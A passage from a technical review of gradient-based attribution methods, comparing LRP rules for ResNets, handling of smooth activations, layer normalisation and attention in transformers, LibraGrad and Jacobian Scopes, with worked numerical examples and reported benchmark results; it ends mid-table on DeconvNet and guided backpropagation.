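All three rules conserve the total, but only the first reproduces gradient × input and gives x₂ the correct sign. Setting x₂ to zero raises f from 2 to 8, so x₂ lowers the output by 6, yet the other two rules give it a positive score. Occlusion, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give (8, −6) here, because f is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, neither of which has a bias.

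By the path argument, the original LRP can be applied directly to skips that change the size of their input. Such a skip is a linear layer, so the basic rule divides the relevance at the sum and then passes the skip's share through the weight matrix, as in any other layer. Otsuki and colleagues disagree, writing that the original LRP cannot be applied directly to these skips.

### Large scores that cancel

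A practical weakness of the basic rule is that the two shares can be very large when the skip and the block nearly cancel. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, illustrate this by adding the vectors u = (eᵃ, eᵇ) and v = (1 − eᵃ, 1 − eᵇ). Each entry of the sum is 1. If each entry of the sum has a relevance of 1, the entries of u receive eᵃ and eᵇ, and those of v receive 1 − eᵃ and 1 − eᵇ. The total relevance is still 2, but with a = b = 5 the scores are about 148 for each entry of u and −147 for each entry of v.

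Such large, opposite scores describe the calculation correctly if the block subtracts almost everything the skip carries. Often they also trace back to the same features. For y = x − 0.99x, the skip receives 100 times the relevance of y and the block receives −99 times, and the two add up to the correct score at x. The main danger is rounding, because 32-bit floating-point numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so the difference between two huge scores may be mostly error.

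Chefer and colleagues fix the problem by rescaling. Let U and V be the totals that the basic rule gives to u and v, and let R be the relevance that arrives at the sum. They multiply all the scores of u by one factor and all the scores of v by another, so that the new totals are

|U|/(|U| + |V|) · R and |V|/(|U| + |V|) · R.

In their example, this gives every entry a score of about 0.5. They prove that the rescaling conserves the total and keeps both new totals between 0 and R. They tested the complete method on two transformers, one for images and one for text, but not on a ResNet.

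The rescaling that bounds the scores can also reverse their signs. In the skip example, U is 8 and V is −6, so the rescaled scores are 1.14 and 0.86, the same as sharing by absolute size, and the second total has changed from negative to positive. In a larger block, this reverses the sign of every score in the branch. If the −6 consisted of 4 and −10, they would become about −0.57 and 1.43, so evidence for the class would appear as evidence against it, and vice versa.

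A program can avoid the huge intermediate scores without changing the result. As the earlier proof showed, the relevance of a unit is its activation times a backpropagated quantity, so the program can backpropagate that quantity and multiply only once, at the input. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, implement the epsilon rule for ReLU networks this way. Their program runs ordinary backpropagation but replaces the slope of each ReLU with a/(a + ε), where a is the ReLU's output. It needs no special rule for skips, because backpropagation copies the incoming quantity to both branches of a sum. Bassi and colleagues say it is about a tenth as long as their earlier LRP program, which needed separate code for each architecture. They use it on ResNets and on DenseNets, whose skips concatenate layer outputs instead of adding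 them.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, report that the epsilon rule overflowed on ResNet-50 unless ε was larger than 1, which gave poor heatmaps. Part of the reason may be that their printed formula adds ε to the sum in the denominator without matching the sum's sign, so a negative sum can move closer to zero. This hardly matters in a plain ReLU network, where units with negative sums are inactive and receive no relevance. In a residual block, however, no ReLU follows the last convolution before the addition, so its output can be negative and still receive relevance.

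### Two LRP rules designed for ResNet

At a skip connection, Otsuki and colleagues split relevance between the summed branches in proportion to their absolute values, separately for each entry of the sum. In the other layers they use a rule that counts only positive weights, and they start from the predicted probability instead of the logit. Except in the first layer, where pixel values can be negative, every step multiplies the relevance by a fraction between 0 and 1, so no unit can count as evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues had rejected splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values for a similar reason. Otsuki and colleagues also round the pixel scores to eight levels because the unrounded heatmaps concentrated too much on irrelevant regions.

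They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are added to a blank image, starting with those with the highest attribution. The deletion score is the same average as pixels are removed from the photograph in that order, so lower is better. The main measure is insertion minus deletion, in percentage points. Their method scored 54.5, compared with 37.1 for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. LRP with the epsilon rule scored 1.1, DeepLIFT −0.7 and integrated gradients −1.1. On photographs of 200 bird species, the new method scored 58.2 and the best alternative 45.7.

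The sharing rule explains only a small part of this. Otsuki and colleagues also tried equal sharing, and versions in which skips without a weight matrix receive no relevance:

| Relevance through plain skips | Sharing rule | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 51.0 |
| No | Absolute size | 51.0 |
| Yes | Equal | 51.7 |
| Yes | Absolute size | 54.5 |

Sharing by absolute size instead of equally adds 2.8 points, based on a single run with no margin of error. Rounding adds far more. One version scores 51.0 with rounding and 37.6 without it, which is barely above Grad-CAM. Rounding leaves an average of more than 6,000 pixels per level in a 224 by 224 image, so the order within a level depends on how the software breaks ties. Replacing the positive-weight rule with the epsilon rule in the later blocks adds another 9.9 points, for a total of 64.4. Even without rounding, the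 method scores far above the paper's standard LRP, so post-processing explains only part of the improvement.

Otsuki and colleagues also confirmed on 100 images that the relevance at each of three depths of the network adds up to the predicted probability. They treat this as a necessary condition for a valid explanation, but equal sharing and the basic rule also meet it.

Nyiri and Gibaru depart further from the gradient. To avoid dividing by small sums, they drop the denominator of the LRP rule altogether. A unit's score is its activation times the weighted sum of the scores above it, apart from constants that depend on the size of the layers. Without the division, the hidden activations no longer cancel. In the two-unit network without biases, at (2, 1), the output's score is 7 and the hidden units receive 3 × 1 × 7 = 21 and 1 × 4 × 7 = 28. The scores of the features, ignoring the constants,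 are then

x₁: 2 × 21 + 2 × 28 = 98, and x₂: −21 + 2 × 28 = 35.

Gradient × input gives (8, −1). The new rule gives more weight to paths through strongly active units, so most of x₂'s credit comes through h₂ and its score is positive.

Nyiri and Gibaru describe their method as conserving the output up to a factor. This condition is very weak if the factor may vary, because any scores with a non-zero total then satisfy it. Here the total is 133, which is 19 times the output, but at (4, 2) the total is 76 times the output.

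In a residual block, Nyiri and Gibaru rescale the scores of each branch so that their total is the same at the block's input as at its output, then add the branches. If both branches start from the full scores of the sum, this is equal sharing up to a factor, so the skip example gives (1, 1) after rescaling to the output. The rescaling again requires dividing by a total that can be close to zero, an exception they acknowledge.

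They tested the method by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, blacking out the rest and measuring accuracy. On a classifier of cats and dogs without skip connections, keeping 15 per cent of the input values gave an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the best other LRP rule. For ResNet-50 they used 2,000 images, two per class, and again found higher accuracy. But there they compared the method only with a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately, because they considered the epsilon rule and another variant unsuitable for that network. The ResNet-50 results therefore show an advantage over that rule, but not over gradient × input, which they did not test.

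### Checkerboards from strided layers

Some residual blocks halve the height and width of the image. The skip in such a block usually applies its weight matrix at every second position in each direction (a stride of 2), so three of the four positions in every two-by-two square receive no gradient through the skip. Nyiri and Gibaru found visible artefacts when they added the scores of the two branches without rescaling, and they blame similar artefacts in earlier work mostly on the skip.

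A one-dimensional example with four inputs shows where the pattern comes from:

f = x₁ + ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2) + x₃ + ReLU((x₃ + x₄)/2).

The skip connection reads only x₁ and x₃, while the block reads all four inputs. When every input is 1, the gradient is (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers f by 1.5, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only 0.5, so the alternating pattern reflects the network's greater dependence on x₁ and x₃ rather than noise.

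Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied these patterns in ResNets, for strided convolutions in general and not only for those on skips. A larger filter with a stride of 2 has the same effect, because different pixels meet different weights. The patterns dominated heatmaps computed at hidden layers, while heatmaps at the input showed no such checkerboard. The researchers tried three remedies, leaving the network's first strided layer alone each time:

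- They replaced each strided convolution by a smoother substitute, which they trained to give the same output.
- They left the network unchanged but averaged the gradient over four slightly shifted copies during the backward pass.
- They averaged over four shifted inputs in the forward pass, which changes the network's predictions.

For the plain gradient, these reduced the differences between neighbouring pixels by 12.6, 19.5 and 21.8 per cent on average. With the trained substitute, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent. Averaging in the forward pass lowered it to 73.00 per cent, and lowered the smaller ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.29 to 53.25 per cent.

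The smoother heatmaps were not clearly more faithful. With DeepLIFT at hidden layers, the trained substitute raised the insertion score by 2.14 per cent but worsened the deletion score by 11.8 per cent. Averaging the gradient raised the insertion score by 0.84 per cent but worsened the deletion score by 16.2 per cent. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some pixels more than others because of its strides. If so, part of the checkerboard correctly describes the network, and removing it makes the heatmap easier to read but less accurate.

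The grid patterns that Otsuki and colleagues saw in their heatmaps may have the same origin. But strides cannot fully explain the grids, which appeared when they split relevance by absolute size but not when they split it equally with the same strides.

### Whether better test scores justify leaving the gradient

Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the scores. In the skip example, gradient × input and sharing by absolute size both rank x₁ above x₂, so they get the same test result. Yet gradient × input gives x₂ a contribution of −6, while sharing by absolute size gives it +0.86. A higher test score is therefore a good reason to use a heatmap to find the region that a classifier needs, but not to read its numbers as contributions to the output.

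Finding regions may not require changing the rule. Herdt and colleagues computed DeepLIFT and integrated gradients at hidden layers, where each position covers a larger patch of the image. In six of eight comparisons, the best result came from a hidden layer rather than the input. On ResNet-50, DeepLIFT at an early hidden layer of the original network had the best deletion score, 0.044, compared with 0.147 for Grad-CAM. The pixel-level methods in Otsuki and colleagues' comparison may therefore have scored poorly as much because of their resolution as because of how they distribute the output.

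Training experiments give a stronger reason to depart slightly from the gradient. Bassi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to recognise 120 dog breeds from photographs with a number added to the background that gave away the breed. An ordinary classifier learned to rely on the number. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 1 with the number present and 0.547 without it. The researchers then added a penalty for relevance in the background. When they computed relevance with the epsilon rule, their main versions scored between 0.80 and 0.91 whether or not the number was there. When they used gradient × input, the network did not use the number but scored only 0.55, because training did not converge properly.

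They attribute the failure to noise in gradient × input for deep networks and large images. On small digit images with the shallower ResNet-18, accuracy was only slightly lower with gradient × input (0.949) than with the epsilon rule (0.967 to 0.983). The experiment measures how well a penalty guides training, which it can do even if the scores aren't the correct shares of the output. Still, the result gives a practical reason to use a non-zero ε. The epsilon rule in their program returns to gradient × input as ε goes to zero, unlike the rules that share relevance equally or by absolute size.

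## Smooth activations, gates, normalisation and attention

Transformers also have skip connections, but they contain operations that a ReLU network lacks. Their activations are smooth, their gates multiply one activation by another, and their normalisation layers divide by a number that depends on the input. Attention combines multiplication with a softmax. Each of these operations can make gradient × input add up to the wrong total, even in a network without biases. The usual remedy is to treat some of the factors as constants during the backward pass, which corrects the total but doesn't explain how the input determines those factors.

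### Slopes and ratios of smooth activations

LRP replaces an activation's slope f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z. The two are equal for a ReLU but not for the following activations:

- tanh, which rises from −1 to 1;
- the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1;
- softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a rounded version of the ReLU;
- GELU, zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

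| Activation | f(0) | Slope at z = 2 | Ratio at z = 2 | Slope at z = 0.1 | Ratio at z = 0.1 | Ratio at z = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 5.25 | −4.75 |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 7.44 | −6.44 |
| GELU | 0 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Because tanh is zero at zero, its ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid and softplus are not zero at zero, which adds a second term:

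f(z)/z = (f(z) − f(0))/z + f(0)/z.

The first term is again the average slope. The second does not depend on how the unit responds to its input, and its magnitude grows without bound as z approaches zero. For the sigmoid at z = 0.1, the terms are 0.25 and 5. At z = −0.1 the second term is −5, so LRP passes relevance back with the wrong sign even though the sigmoid is increasing. In effect, LRP attributes the constant f(0) to the unit's inputs. DeepLIFT avoids this because it subtracts the activation at the baseline.

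Ancona and colleagues trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST with each of four activations: ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. Accuracy hardly depended on the activation, ranging from 97.9 to 98.1 per cent for the fully connected network and from 98.6 to 99.1 per cent for the convolutional one. But LRP failed with the sigmoid and softplus. Its scores were concentrated on a few pixels, and their sums did not predict how the output changed when random sets of pixels were set to zero. The researchers suspect the cause is the unbounded ratio, which only the stabiliser ε limits. The table supports this explanation, though they did not test it separately, for example by subtracting f(0) from the activation and adding it to the next layer's biases. LRP had no such problem with tanh. In the fully connected tanh network, gradient × input came closer to occlusion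 than the other gradient-based methods did, so a method that averages slopes is not always closer to the effect of removing a single feature.

GELU has a different structure. It multiplies z by a gate, Φ(z), so its ratio is simply the value of the gate. Its slope has an additional term for the change in the gate:

f′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z),

where φ is the normal density. Applying the LRP ratio to GELU is therefore the same as running ordinary backpropagation with the gate held constant. The same holds for SiLU, zσ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. A ReLU is also z times a gate, but its gate is either 0 or 1 and has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so holding it constant changes nothing.

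Holding GELU's gate constant instead of differentiating through it can change the sign of the multiplier passed back. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and at z = −2 its slope is −0.09, so a small increase in z lowers the output. The gate there is 0.02, so holding it constant gives a positive multiplier.

### From softplus back to ReLU

Integrated gradients has no trouble with softplus. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* replaces every ReLU in a network with

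s(z) = ln(1 + eᵃᶻ)/a,

which approaches the ReLU as a increases. The paper proves that the integrated gradients of the smooth network then approach those of the ReLU network, provided the line from the baseline to the input spends none of its length on the network's kinks. Someone who replaces the ReLUs with a sharp enough softplus will therefore get nearly the same attributions.

The earlier two-unit network without biases shows why the proof needs this condition. At (1, 1), the whole line from zero runs along the kink between the gradients (4, −1) and (1, 2). The slope of softplus at zero is 1/2 for every a, so the scores of the smooth networks approach (2.5, 0.5), halfway between the two gradients. Smoothing gives definite scores where the original network has none, but they differ from the (1, 2) that most software reports.

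LRP's ratio, s(z)/z, is less well behaved. It approaches the ReLU's ratio as a grows for any fixed nonzero z, but it depends only on the product az, so it is still 7.44 at z = 0.1/a, however large a is. A sharper softplus therefore narrows the range of z in which the scores explode without lowering the scores at points with the same az.

### Products

The simplest product is f = x₁x₂. At (2, 3) the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so gradient × input gives (6, 6), which adds up to twice the output. The function is homogeneous of degree 2, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives half of these scores, (3, 3). Occlusion gives (6, 6), the same as gradient × input, because setting either input to zero removes the entire output.

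Integrated gradients divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 12 and the scores are (8, 4), whereas the Shapley value would give each feature 6. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* makes this comparison and argues for integrated gradients with a more extreme case, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where the Shapley value still gives half the credit to x₂ although x₁ supplies 100 of the 101 factors. The argument is reasonable if credit should reflect how often a feature appears as a factor. But the output would be zero if either feature were zero, which is an equally clear reason to split the credit evenly.

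Ancona and colleagues point out that products also break DeepLIFT's completeness, and give the example

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

At the input (3, 2), both ReLUs output 2, so h is 4. At the zero baseline, h is 0. DeepLIFT's multiplier is 2/3 for the first ReLU, whose input rises from −1 to 2, and 1 for the second. Their formulation leaves the derivative of the product itself unchanged, so each score also includes a factor of 2, the output of the other ReLU. The scores are 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x₂. They add up to 8, twice the correct total. Integrated gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4.

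The reason is a cross term. If two factors u and v change by Δu and Δv, their product changes by

vΔu + uΔv − ΔuΔv,

where u and v are the values at the input. Using the ordinary derivative counts the first two terms and misses the third. Multiplying each change by the average of the other factor's values at the baseline and the input gives the correct total. In the example this changes both scores from 4 to 2. They then satisfy completeness but still differ from integrated gradients.

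The problem arises in LSTMs, recurrent networks that multiply their stored signals by sigmoid gates with values between 0 and 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT matched integrated gradients poorly in an LSTM, and they advise against using this version of DeepLIFT for such networks. Other researchers have adapted LRP to LSTMs by treating each gate as a constant weight, so all the credit goes to the signal.

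For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), holding x₂ constant gives attributions of (6, 0), holding x₁ constant gives (0, 6), and halving both derivatives gives (3, 3). All three sum to the output, 6. Mehri and colleagues prove more generally that if both factors satisfy the full gradient's equation, multiplying one factor's derivative by a and the other's by 1 − a gives the correct total for any number a. Completeness therefore doesn't determine how much credit belongs to a gate and how much to the signal it controls.

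### Division and layer normalisation

Division, by contrast, makes the attributions cancel. The quotient x₁/x₂ is 3 at (6, 2), but gradient × input gives (3, −3), which sums to zero. This happens wherever the quotient is defined, because scaling both features by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

Layer normalisation contains such a division. For each token, which is a word fragment or an image patch that the network represents as a vector, it computes

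yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It usually then applies a learned scale and shift. Unlike batch normalisation after training, which uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, it recomputes both for every input.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out what happens to gradient × input when it passes backwards through this layer. If the scores at the layer's output add up to R, those at its input add up to

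R · ε/(σ² + ε).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". It happens because the layer is designed to remove scale. If ε is negligible, multiplying the whole vector by a positive number doesn't change the output, so the slope in that direction is zero.

Take the vector (4, 2, 4, 2), with mean 3 and variance 1, and let f be the first entry of the normalised vector, which is 1. The methods give these scores, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and zero baselines:

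| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 13.9 | −0.5 | −11.9 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 9.00 | −0.01 | −8.94 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Denominator held constant | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 2.41 | 0.095 | −0.41 | 0.095 | 2.19 |

Exact integrated gradients is complete, but the scores of x₁ and x₃ depend on ε. They grow in size with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a constant added only to avoid division by zero largely determines them. This happens because the baseline is zero. Along the line from zero to the input, the normalised vector stays almost the same except very close to zero, where nearly all of the change in output happens.

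A sum over evenly spaced points misses that short stretch. Mehri and colleagues prove that with any fixed number of points, the total approaches zero as ε does. In the example, the total is 0.03 with 50 points and only 0.49 with 300, the upper end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient. Checking the sum, as they advise, would reveal the error, but correcting it by adding points could take a lot of computation.

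Holding the denominator constant makes the layer linear, so the scores add up to the output whatever ε is. But it also ignores the inputs' effect on the spread. Increasing x₂ raises the mean, which lowers f, and reduces the spread, which raises f. For a small change the two effects cancel exactly, so the true slope is 0. Counting only the first effect gives x₂ a score of −0.5. Setting x₂ to zero lowers f from 1 to 0.90, so its occlusion score is positive.

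The collapse is more serious for tokens than for single entries, because researchers usually add up the scores of a token's entries to get one score for the word or patch. Layer normalisation usually computes the mean and variance separately for each token's vector, so this total collapses for every token. Ali and colleagues instead describe the mean and variance as running over tokens. In many transformers, each attention or feed-forward block starts with normalisation, so rescaling a token's vector doesn't change the normalised vector that the block uses. For scores computed at the input of such a block, the token's gradient × input therefore reflects only what passes through the skip connection, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

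### Attention

An attention layer lets each token collect information from other tokens. For one receiving token, the output is a weighted average

y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, with pᵢ = eˢⁱ/Σₖ eˢᵏ,

where sᵢ measures how well token i matches the receiving token's query, a vector computed from the receiving token. Learned weight matrices and a scaling factor enter the actual calculation of sᵢ. The output depends on each token xᵢ in two ways, through the average itself and through the weights.

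Consider two tokens with single-number values x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, a query u = 1, and matches sᵢ = uxᵢ. The attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and y is 2.76. (In a real network, the receiving token is usually also one of the tokens in the average. Here the query is separate, to show its share.)

| Method, zero baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Query u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.27 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 3.60 |
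| Integrated gradients | 2.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.76 |
| Weights held constant | 2.64 | 0.12 | 0 | 2.76 |
| Occlusion | 2.03 | −0.10 | 0.76 | 2.70 |

Gradient × input exceeds the output by 0.84. Ali and colleagues show that this excess equals twice the covariance between the matches and the token values, which is 0.42 here, with the attention weights as probabilities. They derive the formula for inputs that average to zero, but a scaling argument gives it without that assumption. If all the tokens and the query grow by a factor of 1 + t, for a very small t, each match grows by a factor of about 1 + 2t, because it is a product of two of them. The average therefore rises by ty from the larger values and by 2t times the covariance from the shift in the weights. The covariance is rarely zero in a trained network, since the network computes the matches from the tokens. Different attention heads,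 which are parallel copies of this calculation with their own learned matrices, can therefore get too much or too little credit relative to each other.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalisation as constants. The attention layer then becomes a linear layer with weights pᵢ, to which the basic LRP rule applies. Neither change needs a new backward pass. A programmer blocks the gradient through the weights and the denominator with a standard command ("detach" in PyTorch), then computes gradient × input as usual. This takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient, and often less, because it skips part of the calculation.

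With the weights held constant, the query gets a score of exactly zero, even though setting it to zero in the example makes the two weights equal and lowers the output from 2.76 to 2. The score for x₂ is positive, which is the wrong sign by the standard of occlusion. Removing x₂ raises the output slightly because the layer can then put more weight on x₁, and holding the weights constant ignores this competition.

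A heatmap made this way can show which tokens supplied the information that the layer passed on, but not why the layer attended to those tokens. Suppose a model answers a question by copying a name from an earlier sentence, and the wording of the question determines which name the model copies. The heatmap credits the name for the content it supplied, but credits the words of the question only for any content they supplied themselves, which may be very little, even though they directed the attention.

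### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues extend this approach to the other operations that break completeness. Their method, LibraGrad, leaves the network's predictions unchanged and alters only the backward pass:

- In attention, the gradient passes through the token values but not through the weights.
- In GELU and SiLU, the gate is constant.
- In layer normalisation, the denominator is constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two branches that both compute features from the same input, as in the common SwiGLU layer, the gradient through each branch is halved.

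The last rule gives both branches credit, but it doesn't work for attention. Halving gives the correct total only if each factor satisfies the full gradient's equation on its own, and attention weights don't, because of the softmax. Mehri and colleagues therefore block the path through the attention weights altogether. In SwiGLU, the first branch contains a SiLU whose gate is already held constant, so both factors are linear apart from their biases.

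Halving the slope at each product corrects totals that dividing once at the end cannot correct. For the earlier function x + x² at x = 3, halving the slope of the square alone gives a score of 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, which equals the function's output. With all four changes, the feature scores and the bias terms add up to the output of the whole transformer.

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on image transformers using two scores. The removal score, computed on 1,000 images from each dataset, measures how much accuracy the model loses when patches are removed in order of their attribution scores. The segmentation score, computed on 5,000 images, measures how well the heatmap matches the object's outline. Higher is better for both. The table gives averages over seven models, six large and one small.

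| Method | Removal score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| Gradient × input with LibraGrad | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 64.2 | 67.9 |

AttnLRP is a 2024 version of LRP for transformers. FullGrad+ adds the gradient × input scores from every layer to the bias terms. On these averages, LibraGrad raises gradient × input from barely above random to the level of AttnLRP, and raises FullGrad+ well above both.

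Mehri and colleagues attribute the gains to restored completeness, but their own results make this uncertain. Even with LibraGrad, FullGrad+ attributions do not sum to the output, because the method counts what passes through each layer again at the next one. Gradient × input without the bias terms is not complete either. LibraGrad does make plain FullGrad complete, reducing its average error in the total from 11.0 to 0.0 on 100 images, as the proof requires. Balanced gradients evidently help, but the best removal scores come from a method whose attributions do not sum to the output.

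The LibraGrad paper also describes the improvement as universal, which is slightly too strong. On hospital X-rays, LibraGrad worsened the removal score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6. On one of the seven models, it worsened the segmentation score of GradCAM+, a multi-layer relative of Grad-CAM, from 60.3 to 46.7. LibraGrad did better in most of the other comparisons, often by a wide margin.

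To find out which changes matter, the researchers undid them one at a time in FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a small image transformer that uses SwiGLU:

| Version | Removal score |
|---|---|
| All changes | 71.7 |
| Ordinary gates in activations | 71.6 |
| No halving in SwiGLU | 67.0 |
| Ordinary attention | 65.2 |
| Ordinary normalisation | 49.9 |
| Ordinary attention and normalisation | 61.2 |
| No changes | 48.0 |

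Normalisation matters most, which fits the collapse of its scores, but the effects are not additive. With ordinary normalisation restored, restoring ordinary attention as well raises the score from 49.9 to 61.2. Holding the attention weights constant therefore helps only if the normalisation denominators are also held constant, at least in this model. Activation gates hardly matter, and Mehri and colleagues suggest that this is because the gates often operate near saturation.

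That last result is hard to reconcile with another comparison. On ViT-L, a standard image transformer with GELU activations and no SwiGLU, Ali and colleagues' rules and gradient × input with LibraGrad should differ only in how they treat GELU. Yet Ali and colleagues' rules have a removal score of 33.2, compared with 40.5 for gradient × input with LibraGrad and 33.9 for unmodified gradient × input. Either the GELU gates matter much more in ViT-L than in EVA2-S, or the program that Mehri and colleagues used for the older method differs in some other way, so the comparison is weak evidence against Ali and colleagues' rules. Ali and colleagues report that their method beat the existing ones on most tasks in their own tests on text, images and molecules.

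The older rules also had an average error of 216 in the total, mostly because of EVA2-S, which had an error of 1,233. These rules do not correct the products in SwiGLU, so each SwiGLU layer can inflate the scores, and the errors can compound across layers. They also omit the bias terms, which count towards the error.

### Constants depend on how the network is written

Holding a factor constant requires deciding which part of a formula is the factor. The product x₁x₂ can also be written as

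((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

If we write the product x₁x₂ in terms of squares and treat each square as a number times a constant copy of itself, the scores at (2, 3) are (3, 3). If we keep the original product and treat x₂ as a constant gate, the scores are (6, 0). Both sets of scores are complete, but they differ for the same function, so these methods lack implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues required and ordinary gradients have.

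A transformer's architecture suggests a natural division between the attention weights, which determine where information comes from, and the token values, which carry it. This division is reasonable for a user who wants to know how information moved through a particular network. It is less suitable for predicting what would happen if the input changed, because the attention weights and normalisation denominators would also change.

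### Language models with ordinary gradients

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets every part of the transformer vary, including these terms, and uses ordinary gradients to find which earlier tokens most affect a language model's next-word prediction. Each token's score is the length of a gradient vector, so it has no sign and measures sensitivity rather than a share of the output.

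The three versions differ in the quantity whose gradient they take. Semantic Scope uses the logit of a chosen word, so it closely resembles a saliency map, but with one value per token instead of one per pixel. Fisher Scope uses the direction in the final hidden vector along which a small step changes the whole predicted distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the length of that vector, which affects how strongly the model favours its top words. Each version needs only one backward pass.

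Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had two tasks, to predict the last word of a story passage and the last word of a translated sentence. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope significantly outperformed the better of gradient × input and integrated gradients, though often by a small margin. For the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 on story passages, the average fall was 1.17 for Fisher Scope, 1.12 for gradient × input, 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for random tokens. Integrated gradients was clearly the best method in one combination, Gemma-3 4B on translation.

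The good performance of ordinary gradients here is consistent with the collapse under layer normalisation, because Liu and colleagues compute gradient × input differently. They multiply each entry of a token's vector by its derivative, then take the length of the result instead of adding up the entries. Positive and negative entries cannot cancel in a length, so a token whose signed total is near zero can still get a high score. However, the scores no longer divide the output among the tokens or distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it. The experiment did not test whether holding attention weights and denominators constant would improve the ranking.

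The weak results of integrated gradients may have two causes. Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of content, for distorting the gradients near the all-zero baseline. Normalisation may also contribute, because the 20-point sum they used can miss rapid changes close to that baseline, as the 50-point sum did in the single-layer example.

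## Backward rules and averages that depart from the gradient

On a ReLU network without biases, the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reduce to gradient × input, but several other popular methods do not. The deconvolutional network, guided backpropagation and some LRP rules discard negative signals during the backward pass, and their heatmaps can depend very little on the class being explained. SmoothGrad averages the ordinary gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Grad-CAM averages it over positions in a hidden layer.

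### Three masks at a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to show which pattern in an image made a particular hidden unit respond. It sets every other activation in that unit's layer to zero and sends the remaining one back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with backpropagation layer by layer. Both apply the same flipped filters at a convolution, and both send the signal through a max-pooling layer to the position that held the largest value in the forward pass. They differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation passes a signal back if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, while DeconvNet passes it back if the signal itself is positive.

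Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualisation generalises DeconvNet, since it also works for units in fully connected layers. The two methods otherwise differ only in how they handle ReLUs, but that difference matters a great deal. In a ReLU network without max-pooling, the backward pass depends on the image only through the state of the ReLUs, which DeconvNet ignores. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that DeconvNet therefore produces the same picture for every image, up to scale.

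Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, ran into this problem when DeconvNet gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers of an image classifier without pooling layers. They therefore combined the two masks, so that a signal passes only if both it and the ReLU's input are positive, and called the result guided backpropagation. They wanted to keep out negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation being visualised. The heatmaps were much sharper, both on this network and on a second one trained with max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and acknowledge that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

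The earlier two-unit network shows the difference if the second hidden unit counts against the output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), f = 3h₁ − h₂.

The signals reaching h₁ and h₂ from above are 3 and −1. Both units are active at (2, 1), but only h₂ is active at (1, 2). In the table, z is the ReLU's input and s is the signal from above.

| Method | Passes s if | Result at (2, 1) | Result at (1, 2) |
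|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | (2, −5) | (−1, −2) |
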